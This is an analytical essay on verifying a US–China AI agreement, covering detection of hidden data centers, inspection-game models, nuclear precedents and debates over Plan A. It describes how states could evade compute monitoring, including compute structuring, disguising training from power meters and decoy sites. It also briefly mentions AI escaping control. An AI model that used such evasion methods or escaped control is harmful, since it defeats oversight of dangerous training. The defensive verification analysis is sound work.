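But the network can detect events that it can't identify. In June 2020 it recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart near Lop Nur, China's former test site. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test if the yield is about 500 tonnes or more. The two events were far below that, and the organisation said it could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone. Rudaw reports that its head, Robert Floyd, later told reporters it was "way less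 confident" below 500 tonnes. The treaty provides further tools for such cases, but nobody can use them until nine more countries ratify it. A monitor that saw an unexplained large building in a satellite image would have much the same problem if it had no right to inspect the building.

The analogy with seismic monitoring is weakest in the physics. An explosion sends waves through thousands of kilometres of rock, so stations outside a country can detect it, and seismologists can calculate how well. A data center sends out no such signal. Whether a monitor notices one depends on its cooling design, the quality of local records and what else is nearby, so the monitor would have to measure its detection thresholds by experiment. It could remove the labels from images of declared data centers and see how many its analysts recognised. This test would probably overestimate the detection rate,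 because undeclared sites may look more ordinary.

Test-ban monitors also know some of the best places to listen. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that recordings of past explosions at known test sites can serve as templates, which may allow detection there down to a few tons or less. Data-center monitors have no list of former secret sites to watch. Unlike an explosion, though, a data center stays in place for years, so monitors have many chances to move their satellites and look again.

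### The IAEA's analysis of paths to a weapon

The IAEA must similarly decide where to send its nuclear inspectors. They worked at over 1,300 locations in 2023, according to NEI Magazine, and the agency increasingly concentrates them based on how a particular state could obtain material for a bomb.

IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the procedure. For each state, analysts list the possible routes, called acquisition paths, such as diverting declared plutonium or building a secret enrichment plant. They estimate how long the state would need to complete each path, using a model secret facility with standard processing times. A path is near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if two to five, and long term if five or more. Shorter paths and more sensitive materials get higher detection goals. The analysts then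 set targets for detecting individual steps on each path and choose inspections and other measures to meet them.

The same reasoning works for a hidden data center. Suppose a path has three steps, and the monitor would detect the chip purchase with probability 0.2, the construction with probability 0.3 and the operating site with probability 0.4. If these detections are independent, the chance of at least one is 66%. To reach a goal of 80%, the monitor could raise the probability of detecting the operating site to about 0.64, or it might improve customs records instead if that were cheaper.

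Thinking in paths also helps the monitor value checks that a region-by-region plan can underrate. A chip may be made in Taiwan, sold through Singapore and installed in Malaysia for a customer in China. A check on the sale could protect against hidden sites in several countries, so the monitor should count its value in all of them.

The IAEA has developed or updated plans under its revised procedure for 45 states. It had already concluded that all nuclear material in each of them was in peaceful use. The expected number of inspections hardly changed, staying the same or falling in almost every state and rising slightly in a few. This suggests that careful targeting can fit within an existing budget. The report doesn't show whether the new plans would catch more violations, which is hard to measure when violations are rare.

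The IAEA's time bands would be much too long for AI. A state that diverted a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. If it had to build the data center first, it would typically need another 18 to 30 months. Most routes would therefore count as near term, and the bands would do little to help the monitor choose between them. Bands of weeks, months and years would be more useful.

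The nuclear method also depends on a fairly stable estimate of how much material a bomb needs. The compute needed for a dangerous AI system has no fixed value and falls as algorithms improve, so a monitor would have to redo its analysis much more often. The IAEA also has not yet tried the revised procedure on the United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI. Both have voluntary offer agreements, and the agency plans to assess later whether to apply the procedure to states with such agreements.

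## What changes when an adversary looks for the gaps?

Before choosing a location, a state that wants an undeclared data center can read the monitor's reports, note when satellites pass over and see which buildings inspectors visit. A monitoring plan that works well against existing sites may then work badly against new ones, because the state will build wherever the plan is weakest.

Game theory is the usual tool for this problem. The players are a monitor and a state that might cheat. Each chooses a plan, and each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that player. The players are in equilibrium if neither could do better by changing only its own plan. The monitor's equilibrium plan is usually partly random, because a state can avoid any fixed pattern it has worked out.

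### One inspection in two months

Mathematicians were modelling arms inspections as games in the 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studied how an inspector should choose what to check, such as items from an assembly line or seismic events under a test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes the classic version of Dresher's game, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than time periods and the inspected state, which can count the visits, violates the agreement in at most one period.

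Suppose an inspector can make one inspection over two months. For the state, an undetected violation is worth 1, a detected one is worth −1, and obeying the rules is worth 0. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose the month, the state can obey in the first month and see whether the inspection happens. Half the time it does, and the state can safely cheat in the second month. Otherwise the state keeps obeying. This strategy gives it 0.5 on average.

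The inspector does better by visiting in the first month only one time in three. A state that cheats in the first month then gets 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. A state that waits gets an uninspected second month one time in three, which is also worth 1/3. The inspector should usually wait because an unused inspection can still deter cheating later.

For n months and m inspections, with the same payoffs, the most the state can expect is:

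C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

Three inspections in 12 months limit the state to 165 ÷ 299, or about 0.55, and the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of about 22%. Hiding past visits from the state helps a little, because three months picked at random would then limit it to 0.5.

von Stengel also covers a state that cheats several times, for instance by stealing nuclear material bit by bit until it has enough for a bomb. The inspector's best odds don't depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This is convenient, because a real monitor doesn't know what it has missed.

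A detected violation may hurt both the state and the inspector, for example by wrecking the agreement. This differs from the assumption so far that whatever the state gains, the inspector loses. When both can lose, the inspector can benefit from announcing a strategy and committing to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. In von Stengel's model, a state that faces announced odds of inspection obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, but would sometimes cheat without the commitment. The state has to believe the announcement, so the inspector might choose its visits by a lottery that both sides can check afterwards.

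### Three regions and an adversary who chooses last

A Stackelberg security game applies the same idea to places. The defender commits to a randomized plan, and the adversary learns the odds and picks the target that suits it best. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang et al., 2020) describes the equilibrium as the plan that gives the defender the best result against such an adversary.

Suppose a hidden data center would be worth 10 to a state in region A, 6 in region B and 4 in region C, and that detection would cost the state 10 anywhere. The monitor has one team, which can search one region a year and always finds a site that is there. It chooses the region at random, so the three detection probabilities add up to 1. If V is the site's value and c is the detection probability, the state's expected payoff is:

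V × (1 − c) − 10 × c = V − c(V + 10)

| Monitor's plan | Detection probability in A, B, C | State's payoff in A, B, C | State's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search A | 1, 0, 0 | −10, 6, 4 | 6 |
| Equal chances | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.3, 0.7, −0.7 | 3.3 |
| In proportion to value | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Same payoff everywhere | 0.46, 0.32, 0.22 | 0.87, 0.87, 0.87 | 0.87 |

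The last plan is the best the monitor can do. It comes from setting the payoff in every region to the same number u, which gives c = (V − u) ÷ (V + 10), and choosing u so that the three probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities in the table are rounded. Searching in proportion to value puts a little too much monitoring on A and leaves B and C slightly more attractive.

Even the best plan leaves the state with a small expected gain, so it doesn't deter cheating. To bring the payoff down to zero, the monitor would need detection probabilities of 0.50, 0.375 and 0.286, which add up to about 1.16, so it needs 16% more capacity. Raising the penalty from 10 to about 12.7 would have the same effect with the original team. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2003) examines the same problem for the IAEA, looking for the least inspection effort that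 would deter every violation across many states.

The example also shows why a monitor should expect displacement, where closer watching in one place moves cheating to another. If a new satellite raised the detection probability in A to 0.8, the state's payoff there would fall to −6, but the state could still get 0.87 in B or C. The monitor would have gained nothing against this state unless it moved some of its older assets out of A. Worse, it might stop seeing signs of cheating in A and conclude that the satellite had deterred the state from cheating at all.

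The odds can be public, but the result of each draw has to stay secret until the team arrives. A state that learned the result early could build in B whenever the team was going to A, and in A otherwise. Its average payoff would rise from 0.87 to about 8.2, almost what it would get with no inspections.

The monitor's chances improve with time, because a data center can't easily move once it is built. If the site had to escape selection in two yearly draws before it was of any use, the chance of detection would be about 70% in A, 54% in B and 40% in C, and the state would lose by cheating in all three. This assumes that the draws are independent and the team never overlooks a site.

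### What happened when police and rangers tried it

Several security services have used such games to plan patrols. At Los Angeles International Airport, a system called ARMOR has randomised vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols since 2007. Airport safety experts helped set the payoffs, which reflected how many people an attack on each terminal might kill. According to Perrault and colleagues, the police then seized many more guns and drugs and kept using the system for ten years. But attacks on airports are rare, so the seizures are only indirect evidence that ARMOR deterred any.

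The U.S. Coast Guard tested a similar system, PROTECT, in Boston and reports that it eliminated the patterns in earlier patrol schedules and sent more patrols to the most valuable sites. Perrault and colleagues write that the Coast Guard reported more illicit activity in the port afterwards, with no extra resources. Better patrols could explain this, but so could a rise in crime. Similarly, a monitor that found more undeclared data centers after changing its methods would not know from that alone whether its detection had improved or more were being built.

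The strongest test was on the Los Angeles metro, where fare evasion is common enough to measure. In 2013, researchers compared game-theoretic patrols with the usual ones over 21 days, and the new patrols caught significantly more evaders. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept disrupting officers' schedules, so the researchers rebuilt it to adjust to interruptions. Satellite plans would similarly need to adjust to cloud and urgent requests. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) says this was the only one of these security systems that anyone had truly evaluated in the field.

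Searching for poachers' snares is closer to the problem of finding hidden sites. At one point, Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres, and a ranger may walk past a snare without seeing it. In an eight-month trial in another Ugandan park, Perrault and colleagues sent rangers to 27 areas that their software rated as high or low risk. The rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas. But the software was trained on records of earlier snares, and no comparable record of undeclared data centers exists.

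All these defenders faced many opponents who made frequent, mostly small decisions. A state planning a billion-dollar data center would do far more research than a fare dodger. The trials are good evidence that randomised plans are practical and can outperform human habits, but weak evidence that such plans would deter a government.

### When the gap is inside a declared cloud

A developer could avoid a limit on training without an undeclared site by renting declared chips from several cloud companies and keeping each job below the size that a provider has to report. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports on large ones.

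Researchers at RAND modelled this as a game and found, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that a developer could in theory have split the training of BLOOM, an open language model, into dozens of smaller jobs. BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 used in the earlier examples, so the result doesn't show that the largest runs could escape detection in the same way. The paper also reports a judgement that detection would be difficult unless providers shared information with each other.

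*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* is more hopeful. It bases a detection method on what cloud providers can realistically observe, and finds that the method detects evasion efficiently across a range of adversary scenarios. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that this depends on every provider being able to tell training from other work. If customers could disguise their training, the method would fail. Adversaries could then seek out the provider with the weakest checks, just as they could build in the least-watched region.

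Changing how software labels a training run doesn't change the energy it uses, which gives the monitor some help. In training, the chips run data forward through the model and then work backward to calculate corrections. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, and those operations add to the energy used.

Disguising a training run can also make it take longer. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested its detector against eight ways of hiding training from a power meter at a known site, and only one worked. In its strongest form, that method hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the method also needed 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. If that held at full scale, a 29-day run would take between 56 and 106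 days, giving inspectors and informants more time to discover it. However, the power data were simulated, and a real adversary might use a method the paper didn't test.

### The record of secret nuclear sites

Governments have been hiding nuclear work from inspectors and rival intelligence agencies for decades, and five cases show how that work was discovered. The times are approximate, and some agencies knew about sites before they disclosed them publicly.

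| Case | What outsiders missed | For how long | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | A large programme to enrich uranium | Nearly ten years | Defeat in the Gulf War, then intrusive inspections and information from defectors |
| Natanz, Iran | An enrichment plant under construction | About two years | An Iranian opposition group, in August 2002 |
| Fordow, Iran | An enrichment plant inside a mountain | About three years | Western intelligence agencies, with a public announcement in September 2009 |
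| Syria | A reactor under construction in the desert | About six years | Intelligence, including photographs taken inside, before Israel bombed it in September 2007 |
| India, 1998 | Preparations for nuclear tests | Weeks | The tests themselves, which India announced |

In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center to check declared material, but these routine inspections did not reveal the secret work elsewhere on the same campus. Inspectors who checked only the declared halls of an AI data center could likewise miss undeclared computing elsewhere on the site.

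In Syria, American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell that it was a reactor until they saw photographs from inside.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) divides the search for undeclared facilities into two steps: getting evidence that one may exist, and then resolving the suspicion. Additional protocols have made the IAEA better at both, but the agency still has no comprehensive process of its own for reliably finding such facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies therefore appear irreplaceable. An AI monitor without them would have to rely more heavily on chip accounting.

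Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor were all discovered before they were fully operational, which left governments time to respond. Data centers offer less time, because one could be planned, built and running within a two-year delay in detection like the one at Natanz.

Whether Natanz counts as undeclared depends on when a site must be declared. Iran argued that it didn't yet have to report the plant, because its agreement at the time required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement could close that loophole by requiring a declaration before construction begins.

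The five cases in the table can't give a detection rate, because the table omits any secret site that was never found. It also omits any site that a state decided not to build because it expected to get caught. The durations are biased too, since the sites hidden longest may still be hidden.

### How much should a monitor reveal?

Announcing a monitoring system's coverage can deter cheating and also reassures states that keep the rules. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of verification, stresses that inspectors should take into account that inspected states behave legally in the vast majority of cases. A government that knows its rival would probably get caught has less reason to start a secret project of its own.

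The argument for secrecy is that a state can learn from what the monitor shows it. In 1995, American satellites spotted India preparing for a nuclear test. US officials confronted the Indian government with the evidence, and India called the test off. This delayed testing by more than two years, but India also learned what the satellites could see. When it prepared again in 1998, it concealed the work much better, and the tests took Washington by surprise.

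The three-region game suggests when the monitor can publish its search odds and when it should keep them secret. If the state's expected payoff is the same in every region, publishing the odds doesn't hurt the monitor, because the state can't gain by switching regions. If the monitor searches in proportion to value, secrecy could help, because a state that didn't know the odds might pick A, the most valuable region, and expect 0 instead of 1.2. Secrecy would help only until the state worked out the plan.

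A state might not work out the monitor's strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) raises legitimate doubts about assuming that attackers always observe the defender's strategy, and gives an example in which the defender's best plan depends on whether they do. In the three-region game, the same odds are the monitor's safest choice whether or not the state observes them, provided the monitor loses exactly what the state gains.

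A monitor could publish how likely it is to find a site of a given size but withhold operational details, such as the names of its informants, the buildings it suspects and how well each sensor works against each type of cooling. Regional gaps are harder to handle, because a published map with a detection threshold of 100 MW in one country and 10 MW in its neighbour would show a cheating state where to build. The monitor would do better to fix the difference before publishing, if it can, but hiding a large gap from the parties would leave them trusting an agreement that doesn't protect them.

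Keeping some monitoring assets secret also helps, because a state can check a planned site only against the sensors it knows about. But assets it doesn't know about don't deter it. If the monitor kept a tenth of its capacity secret and announced the rest, the state would expect a payoff of about 1.4 instead of 0.87 and would be more tempted to cheat. Announcing that secret assets exist, but not where they are, would recover some of the deterrence.

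### Where the models can mislead

The monitor has to guess the adversary's payoffs, and a wrong guess creates a gap. Suppose region C is worth 8 to the state, perhaps because it has a friendly utility there, but the monitor believes it is worth 4. With the probabilities in the table, the state has an expected payoff of about 4.0 in C. If the monitor had known the true value, it could have limited the state to 1.9. A monitor should test its plan against a range of plausible payoffs before adopting it.

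Deterring two states with different interests takes more capacity than deterring either alone. Suppose a second state values regions A, B and C at 4, 6 and 10, the reverse of the first state's values. The plan for the first state would leave the second with about 5.5 in region C. The best single plan for both sets the detection probability at 0.38 in A and C and 0.23 in B, and leaves each state with about 2.3.

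Governments also don't calculate perfectly. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports that defenders did better in experiments when their models allowed for imperfectly rational adversaries, whether novices or security experts played the adversary. A leader may cheat even when the expected payoff is negative if they overestimate the chance of getting away with it.

Some states may accept being detected. If the penalty in the example were 2 instead of 10, making cheating unprofitable would take 2.25 units of detection instead of 1.16. With no penalty, the monitor would have to be certain of finding a site in every region. India in 1998 is an extreme case, since it accepted sanctions and planned to reveal its nuclear tests as soon as they were over. Better monitoring could have given other governments time to object, but the threat of later exposure couldn't have deterred India.

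Late detection has a similar effect. In the game, a state loses the whole value of a site when the monitor finds it. But if the state has already finished training and copied the model elsewhere, it keeps the value and incurs only the penalty. Its payoff in A then rises from 0.87 to about 5.4, and deterring it everywhere would take two full units of detection. A monitoring plan for large training runs should therefore count only detections early enough to stop the run.

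A state could waste the monitor's time with decoys, which are buildings made to look suspicious. A monitor with 20 visits a year can cover a list of 14 buildings. If the state added 26 convincing decoys, the list would grow to 40 and the chance of visiting any particular real site that year would fall to 50%. Convincing decoys are expensive, though, because an empty shell uses little power and a thermal image might rule it out. An agreement could also exempt visits to deliberate decoys from the annual quota.

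The three-region game also leaves out the cost of false alarms, which both sides want to avoid, as *Inspector Leadership* notes.

### How a monitor can test itself

A monitor could find many of its own gaps before an adversary does. Disarmament researchers in the 1950s used "evasion teams", which played the part of a cheating state and looked for ways around proposed inspections. Wasil and colleagues call for similar red-team exercises for AI agreements. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a public contest could run them, alongside pilot programmes. They also warn that, until research advances substantially, states could probably circumvent the monitoring methods that rely on chip features or attached devices.

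The cheapest exercise would use data centers that companies are building anyway. Each year, before reading the new declarations, the monitor's analysts would search the same countries for new data centers and submit a list of what they found. A referee would compare that list with the declarations to measure the share of new sites the analysts found, how long they took and how many false alarms they raised. Like a test on unlabelled images of declared sites, this would somewhat overstate the monitor's ability to find hidden sites.

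Planted test sites would be harder to arrange. A cooperating state would choose a real facility, give the referee a sealed description of it, and then leave it out of its declaration. The referee needs the description beforehand because otherwise a state caught with a real undeclared site could claim that it was a test. Building a large data center just for an exercise would be very expensive, so most test sites would be small, or would be converted buildings with real cooling and power equipment but few chips.

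Small tests can't support strong claims about a monitor's detection rate. If the monitor found 18 of 20 test sites, its measured detection rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of such sites, it would need to find 29 out of 29. It would also have to repeat the tests for each kind of region, because success in Ohio is weak evidence of success in a country with few public records.

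Comparing the lists of two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many sites both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 data centers in a region and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's sites, so it may have found half of all the sites, for a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. If the same sites are hard for both teams to recognise, the true number is higher, so the teams should use different methods where possible, such as satellite images for one and company records for the other.

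Governments relying on the agreement should know the overall detection rate in these tests, even if it is poor. But a detailed list of the test sites that the monitor missed would show an adversary what to copy, so the monitor should fix those weaknesses before describing them.

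## How much coverage is enough for an agreement?

Coverage is enough if monitoring would probably find a hidden data center before it could give its owner a serious advantage. The percentage required depends on the agreement. A small secret project could take the lead if everyone else has stopped improving their AI, but it will probably fall further behind if the rest of the world keeps improving its AI under supervision.

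### Finding a violation in time

Nuclear inspectors judge their work by quantity and timeliness. Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's core purpose as timely detection when a state diverts significant quantities of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg for plutonium. Detection is timely if it comes before the state could finish the weapon, so the IAEA aims to detect missing separated plutonium within about a month.

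Arms control treaties between rivals use a looser standard. The INF Treaty banned a class of US and Soviet missiles. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the US Senate that verification of the treaty would be effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. Small violations could go unnoticed, provided they didn't change the military balance.

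For AI, a significant violation would be one that gives the violator a capability the other parties couldn't offset in time. Nobody has agreed on how much compute that takes. Daley, in War on the Rocks, would have the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Detection is then timely if:

time to notice + time to confirm + time to respond < time to build + time to complete the run

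Suppose confirming a suspicion takes three months and organising a response takes another three. Suppose also that the monitor has a 20% chance each month of recognising a site with 100,000 H100s and a 2% chance of recognising one with 10,000. For a run of 10^26 operations:

| Violation | Time until the run is finished | Monitor must notice within | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site with 100,000 H100s, built in 18 months | 19 months | 13 months | 95% |
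| Old factory converted for 100,000 H100s in six months | 7 months | 1 month | 20% |
| Existing hidden site with 10,000 H100s | 9.5 months | 3.5 months | 7% |
| Secret run on a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s | 1 month | Already too late | 0% |

The same monitor works very well against the first violation but is useless against the last, which only continuous checks at the declared cluster could stop. A faster response can help as much as better satellites. If governments could confirm and respond in two months instead of six, the chance of stopping the converted factory in time would rise from 20% to 67%.

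The coverage needed also depends on what the agreement is for. Daley considers a US–Chinese agreement under which both sides could keep developing AI but would have to declare their largest training runs beforehand. A state that missed one undeclared run would have less warning, which is less serious than obeying a ban while failing to detect the other side's violation. Lower coverage could therefore be enough for such an agreement. Daley's case for the agreement assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

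### What an empty search proves

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a covert project, and an 80% chance that monitoring would find such a project within a year. In 100 such cases, 20 contain a project and monitoring finds 16 of them. If the year passes without a find, 84 cases remain possible, and four of them contain a project, so the chance of a covert project has fallen from 20% to about 5%. If monitoring had a 50% chance of finding a project, 10 of the remaining 90 cases would contain one, and the chance would fall only to about 11%.

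With p for the starting probability (the prior) and d for the detection probability, the calculation is:

chance of a project after an empty search = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

| Prior | After an empty search with d = 50% | With d = 80% | With d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 11% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% |

The value of d has to match the kind of site the rival would use. Suppose a project would be equally likely to use one large site or one small one, and the monitor finds 80% of large sites and 20% of small ones. The average detection rate is 50%, so a year in which the monitor finds nothing leaves an 11% chance that a project exists. Four-fifths of that chance comes from small sites, and another year of the same searching would do little to reduce that part.

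Further years of finding nothing are also weaker evidence than they might seem. A second such year would lower the 5% probability to about 1% only if the monitor had another 80% chance of finding the project, independent of the first year's result. The rival could also start a new project at any time. If the chance of a new project were 5% each year, even a monitor with an independent 80% chance of detection every year could not lower the probability much below 1.3%.

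Whether 5% is low enough depends on the stakes. If an undetected project would harm a government ten times as much as an honest agreement would benefit it, staying in the agreement makes sense as long as the chance of such a project is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. After a year with no detections, the chance is below that threshold if the monitor has an 80% detection probability, but not if it has 50%. If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, the chance has to be below about 1%, which would require a detection probability of about 96%.

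### Where the prior comes from

The 20% is invented, and a government would have to base its own figure on indirect evidence, such as chip smuggling. The documented smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected amount to roughly a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, so a lot of hardware can move outside official channels. They are much weaker evidence of whether the Chinese government would run a secret project, because commercial demand would cause smuggling either way. Smuggling should therefore raise a monitor's estimate of a covert project's possible size more than its estimate of the project's likelihood.

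The history of secret nuclear programmes shows that some states break such agreements, but it isn't enough to estimate the prior probability that a state will cheat. Evidence from informants or intercepted messages could justify raising or lowering that probability sharply. The estimate should also assume that monitoring is in place, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat.

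Two governments, or two parties in one parliament, can therefore honestly disagree about what the same empty search shows. Suppose the monitoring had an 80% chance of finding an undeclared data center if one existed. Someone who put the probability of such a site at 5% before the search would lower it to 1% afterward, while someone who started at 50% would still put it at 17%. Daley warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. The inspected state may then refuse, since providing more assurance usually means exposing more secrets.

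### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The Soviet side also had to consider what inspectors might see along the way. Disagreements about inspection procedures and treaty language were obstacles too. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspections.

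An invented example shows why mathematics couldn't have settled the dispute. If five of 100 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests, inspectors choosing at random would find at least one test 14% of the time with three visits and 31% of the time with seven. Seven visits are better, but the calculation doesn't determine what chance of detection is acceptable. Better seismometers might have eased the dispute by explaining more of the tremors. If only 20 had remained unexplained, including the five tests, three visits would have found at least one test 60% of the time.

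Negotiators on AI could leave out whatever they can't verify, for example by limiting only sites above 100 MW. That would make agreement easier, but smaller sites would remain unrestricted. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons underground for more than 25 years after the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

### Planning for the worst case

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The more damage a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to dismiss any frightening scenario. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never stopped influencing American planning. In AI, people fear a superintelligence that escapes control, or an adversary that crosses a critical threshold first. Panda and McKeon add that uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities can itself push governments into costly behaviour.

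There is a strong argument against rejecting a monitoring system just because it might miss something. A government that planned for the worst would assume that its rival was cheating at the kind of site its monitors were least able to find, so no search could satisfy it. Without an agreement, though, the government would know even less about its rival's compute, and the rival could use all of that compute freely. A 5% chance of a covert project should therefore be compared with the situation without an agreement, rather than with certainty that no covert project exists.

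The argument is weaker if one missed violation could be decisive. A few dozen hidden missiles would hardly have mattered when each superpower had thousands of warheads. Daley points out that an AI race might produce a lasting monopoly, without the mutual vulnerability that supported some nuclear agreements. Governments that believe this have reason to demand very high coverage, but they should have to defend that belief, because it affects how much coverage is enough far more than small differences between sensors do.

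### Can the remainder be made small enough?

Advocates of Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese deal, think locating 98.5% of chips would be enough, because they expect a project using the remaining 1.5% to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the reasoning, a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the supervised ones. They also report that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

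Plan A keeps supervised AI advancing partly to limit what a hidden project could gain. In a discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little while everyone else moves ahead, but might gain a lot during a long halt. The plan is still vulnerable to this because, according to Astral Codex Ten, it would itself pause in the mid-2030s, at AI around the level of the best human experts. From then on, a hidden project would be trying to catch up with AI that was no longer advancing.

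Scher and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would instead measure success by the share of chips whose whereabouts the monitor can account for. They prefer tracking chips to searching for sites, partly because chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate and come from a narrow supply chain that governments can watch.

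They don't claim this would be easy. Once an agreement banned large runs, a violator would probably spread the work across smaller sites, so monitors might have to watch ones with only about 5,000 chips. Most of the methods they review still need years of research. But they think physical access can often replace missing technology, which makes political will the main constraint.

Critics doubt that the political will exists. *AI 2040*, a blog post about Plan A, objects that the deal would let the United States and China each cripple the other's economy by destroying its AI hardware, but would give them no lesser way to settle disputes. Leaders would be trading a vague risk from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but the equivalent alarm for AI would be a panel of experts who often disagree, so either side might fear that the other would destroy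 its hardware for reasons unrelated to AI risk. The post also objects to giving governments equipment that can read AI traffic, because it could be used for mass surveillance.

The same post questions whether China would want the deal. It puts the US lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. As a confident rising power, China may not accept such invasive monitoring to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. A Plan A author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is fair, but it doesn't show that both countries would want one at the same time.

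The critics' objections are mostly about whether governments would sign, so better detection wouldn't answer them. Better detection could even strengthen those objections if it required more access.

### Would a state that fears AI cheat?

A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion argues that a government would probably sign a strict agreement only if it was frightened of AI, and that it might then be too frightened to build a dangerous system in secret. The commenter doubts that anyone except the United States and China could run a covert project with 100,000 chips, puts the chance that spies would discover one at over 70%, and expects that the other side would then bomb it. That estimate assumes governments have already destroyed their most advanced chipmaking equipment, which would be unusually strong evidence that they were frightened.

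Another commenter replies that fear doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, because each country could still gain power by building an AI somewhat more capable than would be best for everyone. If both thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to go slightly above it. The first commenter answers that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them.

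The second commenter is more convincing about incentives, because a state can fear its rival's AI more than its own. It might also start a secret project as insurance, in case the rival already has one. But fear should make a decision to hide 100,000 chips for a decade much rarer than a temptation to go slightly over the limit. For a state that has accepted burdensome restrictions, a prior well below 50% but not close to zero therefore seems reasonable.

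### When the same chips can do more

All these positions become harder to defend if the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling. Developers find better algorithms, so a later run can match an earlier one with fewer operations. The future rate is uncertain, and an agreement might slow it. The table shows how many H100s could match today's run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days, at two illustrative rates:

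| Years from now | Requirement halves every two years | Requirement halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 (13 MW) | 10,000 (13 MW) |
| 3 | about 3,500 (4.6 MW) | 1,250 (1.6 MW) |
| 5 | about 1,800 (2.3 MW) | about 310 (0.4 MW) |
| 10 | about 310 (0.4 MW) | about 10 (0.01 MW) |

At either rate, the site soon drops below roughly 10 MW, the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. If the prior probability of a project is 20%, a year of finding nothing would lower it to 5% with an 80% chance of detection, but only to 11% if the chance of detection fell to 50%, and to 17% if it fell to 20%.

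Plan A's supporters accept part of this. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, agreements between states that don't trust each other become impossible, and says the plan must achieve its aims before then. The plan would get most of its progress from additional compute and discourage work on algorithms, partly by making all research public so that no company could profit from keeping a discovery secret. But publication would also make each discovery available to any covert project. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one critic expects researchers to find a method that works on modest hardware, while another participant thinks about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that estimate is right, a small hidden project would benefit much less from what others publish.

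It also matters whether the danger comes from being ahead or from what the AI can do. If everyone has the same algorithms, improving them doesn't help a project with 1.5% of the world's chips overtake the rest. But if any system above some fixed level of capability could escape control or help make a terrible weapon, a project could be dangerous even if it were far behind the leaders. As the computing power needed to reach that level fell, a number of undeclared chips that was tolerable at first would become dangerous.

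Chip tracking can keep newer chips out of a hidden stock, but it can't stop the owner from running better algorithms on the chips already there. Better algorithms would also weaken a safeguard that Scher and Thiergart favour, which would restrict the data flowing between groups of, for example, 128 chips so that separate groups couldn't train a model together efficiently. If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halved every year, a single group could match today's 10^26-operation training run after a little over six years.

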